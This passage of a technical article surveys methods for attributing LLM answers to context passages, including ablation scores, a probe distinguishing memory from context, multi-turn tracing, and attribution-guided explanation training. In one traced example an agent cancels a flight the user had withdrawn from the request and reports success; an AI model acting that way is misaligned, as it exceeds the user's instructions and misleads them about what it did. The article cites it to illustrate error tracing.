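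The choice of ablations also affects the scores. With only the town passage, the model might guess "Ecuador" because it is the only country in the prompt, so the table gives this case a probability of 0.30. ContextCite's random ablations include such cases. For the model that knew the town, a linear fit to the logits of the four cases gives the birthplace passage a score of 4.66 and the town passage 1.23. The town passage gets credit for helping the model guess, although the model didn't need to guess when it had the birthplace passage. Testing whether the model needed the town passage requires removing only that passage.

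Attention may not distinguish the first two cases. The word "Ecuador" appears in the town passage in both, and a head that responds to the answer word could attend to it whether or not the model's answer depended on it.

### When the model already knows the material

In real use, nobody knows exactly what a model learned in training, so Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity documents. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant passages. Three passages came from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. They shuffled the passages and had GPT-4o join them into one continuous text.

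They first compared how each attribution method ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, gives most weight to the top of the ranking:

$$\text{RBO} = \sum_{d \ge 1} 0.5^d A_d$$

where A_d is the share of passages that the two top-d lists have in common. Identical rankings score 1. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the method and model. For two unrelated rankings of six passages, A_d averages d/6 and the expected score is 0.33, so the lowest results were barely better than chance.

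Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, though the scores should change somewhat if they are meant to measure influence. Rankings this close to chance could also be noisy for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated documents would show how much the rankings change without relevant new knowledge.

An attempt to distinguish learned passages from new ones reached 0.52 at best, barely better than guessing. The rules classified a relevant passage as learned if its score was low and as new if its score was high. This test was harder than checking a label because it classified passages by their source collection, whether or not the model used them.

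The study also shows why step 4 includes a run with only the cited passage. Trinh and colleagues measured how much accuracy the original models gained from the full context. With Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest produced the whole gain on their own, but removing them lost only 44% of it because the other passages contained much of the same information.

Trinh and colleagues tested four methods. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM rely on ablation, and TokenShapley compares the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token. The researchers did not test methods based on attention weights or gradients, so applying the findings to those methods is an inference.

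The argument is fairly strong for AT2, which learns to predict the effects of ablation, and for MIRAGE, which selects answer tokens by how much removing the documents changes the prediction. Plain attention may err in the opposite direction and overstate a passage's influence when the model answers from memory, as happened with the head that Basu and colleagues studied. TokenShapley's scores also changed only slightly after fine-tuning, unlike those of the three ablation methods.

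### A probe for the origin of an answer

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, try to detect directly whether an answer came from the context or from the weights. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. To get reliable training examples, they made sure that only one origin was possible:

1. Take a Wikipedia passage and choose a name in it.
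2. Use three prompts to test whether the model can produce the name without the passage.
3. If it can, delete the name from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
4. If it can't, leave the name in, so that the model has to read it.
5. Ask the model to complete a sentence with the name, and record its hidden states.

The main version of the probe mixes the hidden states h of all layers and applies a linear classifier:

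$$p(\text{from the weights}) = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Big)$$

Training sets the layer weights α as well as w and b. On new passages, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name, across Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the answer could be only partly predicted from the wording of the examples.

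Brink and colleagues then tested whether the probe relied on shortcuts. When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages, the probe attributed 92% of answers to the model's weights, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. When the unrelated passage contained the answer word, performance fell to 0.72. The probe is therefore partly misled when the answer appears in the text, as it often does in retrieved documents.

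For questions that the model could answer from either the context or memory, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the context. If the probe is right, models usually take an answer from a document even when they could have recalled it. Removing the document would then barely change the answer, so a citation of that document would fail the removal test even though it correctly identified the source.

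This evidence is weaker than the main scores because nobody knows the true origin when both sources are available, and the probe's training included no such cases. The weakness with answer words in unrelated passages could also inflate the 87%. Still, the result is a good reason not to call a citation false just because the cited document had little influence.

A probe could help with the second row of the table above, where a cited document supports the statement but no document has much influence. But it can't identify which document the model used. It also has only two categories, and an answer that combines a birthplace from a document with geography from memory fits neither. Brink and colleagues say that a probe works poorly when an answer contains no clear name, and that each model needs its own.

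They also found that the model's error rate rose by up to about 70% when it relied on an irrelevant passage for a question that required its memory, and by about 30% when it relied on its memory for a question that required the context passage.

### Passages that act through earlier text

The five steps treat everything the model wrote earlier as fixed, so they can miss a document that influenced the output through that earlier text, such as written reasoning. This can also happen in a long conversation, when an assistant reads a record, summarises it and later relies on the summary.

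*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's customer service agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent based this on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance entry in the booking record, two facts it had combined in an earlier message. A single round of attribution gave the highest score to the cancellation confirmation, which does not mention insurance.

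Tokengeist repeats the attribution backwards through the conversation:

1. Score all earlier messages for the chosen statement and keep up to three.
2. If a message came from the user or the system's instructions, stop there.
3. If it is the output of a tool, such as a database, go to the assistant message that called the tool.
4. If the assistant wrote it, score everything before it in the same way, and continue for up to eight steps.

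Walker and Ewetz's CAGE method follows similar chains within a single answer. Tokengeist works with any scoring method and takes about three to four times as long as a single round.

Tang and colleagues tested it on 685 conversations with tools. Language models had marked the chain of messages behind each of 3,970 statements, and the researchers reviewed a sample. With average attention, a single round found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset, while Tokengeist found 82% to 94%.

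Much of this gain comes from following the conversation's structure. Tokengeist also raised the share of sources found from 59 to 81% on one dataset and from 40 to 77% on the other when it used text similarity, which doesn't depend on the model's internals. The annotated chains show where the information could have come from, which is closer to showing that a source supports the statement than that it influenced the model. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with these annotations, not with the model's internal causes. Confirming a chain would require removing the original record, having the model rewrite every later message and checking whether the final statement changes.

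Tracing can also show where an error began. In one conversation, the user asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrected this to the hotel only. The agent cancelled the flight anyway and reported success. The chain for that report leads back to the original request rather than the correction. A label such as "as you requested" would identify the source correctly, even though the user no longer wanted the flight cancelled.

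### Training explanations to match the scores

A model may also explain its answer in a few sentences instead of citing a document. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2026) introduces a large benchmark that links models' decisions to their written explanations and to attribution scores, to test how well the explanations match the decisions. It finds that Spearman rank correlation measures this match more reliably than cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores.

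One possible reason is that a single large score can dominate the cosine similarity. Suppose the scores for the decision are 10, 1, 2 and 3 for four words, and those for the explanation are 10, 3, 2 and 1. The cosine similarity is 0.96, although the two sets of scores rank the last three words in opposite orders. The rank correlation is only 0.2.

The study then uses the scores to train the model to give better explanations, through direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely, and here the attribution scores determine which one is preferred. After training, the explanations matched the scores better, and accuracy on the tasks didn't fall. The improvement carried over to other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not produce comparable gains.

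This could make labels more informative, but errors in the attribution method would carry over into them. If the method gives too little weight to documents whose contents the model has already learned, training could teach the model to omit those documents from its explanations. The scores used in training also stop being an independent check, because the model has been trained to match them. Later tests should use ablations or another method not used in training.

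### Who can run the checks

Only the company that built a model can compute its attention weights, hidden states and gradients, unless the model's weights are public. Even ablation requires the probability that the model gives a fixed answer after the context is changed, which chat interfaces don't normally provide. A customer can remove a document, ask the question several times and count how often the answer changes, but this misses smaller effects and can confuse the document's effect with ordinary variation between answers.

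The alternative is to run the closed model's answer through an open model. This worked well for copied phrases and planted instructions, and Tokengeist also beat single-round attribution on transcripts from GPT-4.1. But the scores measure what influences the open model. If GPT-4.1 knew that Otavalo is in Ecuador and the open model didn't, the check could confirm GPT-4.1's citation of the town passage even though GPT-4.1 hadn't used it.

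The exact prompt also matters, even when attention is recomputed with the model that wrote the text. Tang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's attention while writing with attention recomputed from the finished transcript. With the original system instructions included, the ranking of earlier messages was identical in all 36 cases. Without them, the top three messages matched in none of the cases from one dataset and 8% of those from the other. Companies often keep these instructions secret, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce the scores even with the right model.

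Khan and Bhuyan's test needs only the model's text output, so a customer can use it on a closed model. If the citation moves, the customer learns that matching words can lead the model to cite a document, but not which document the model used for the original answer.
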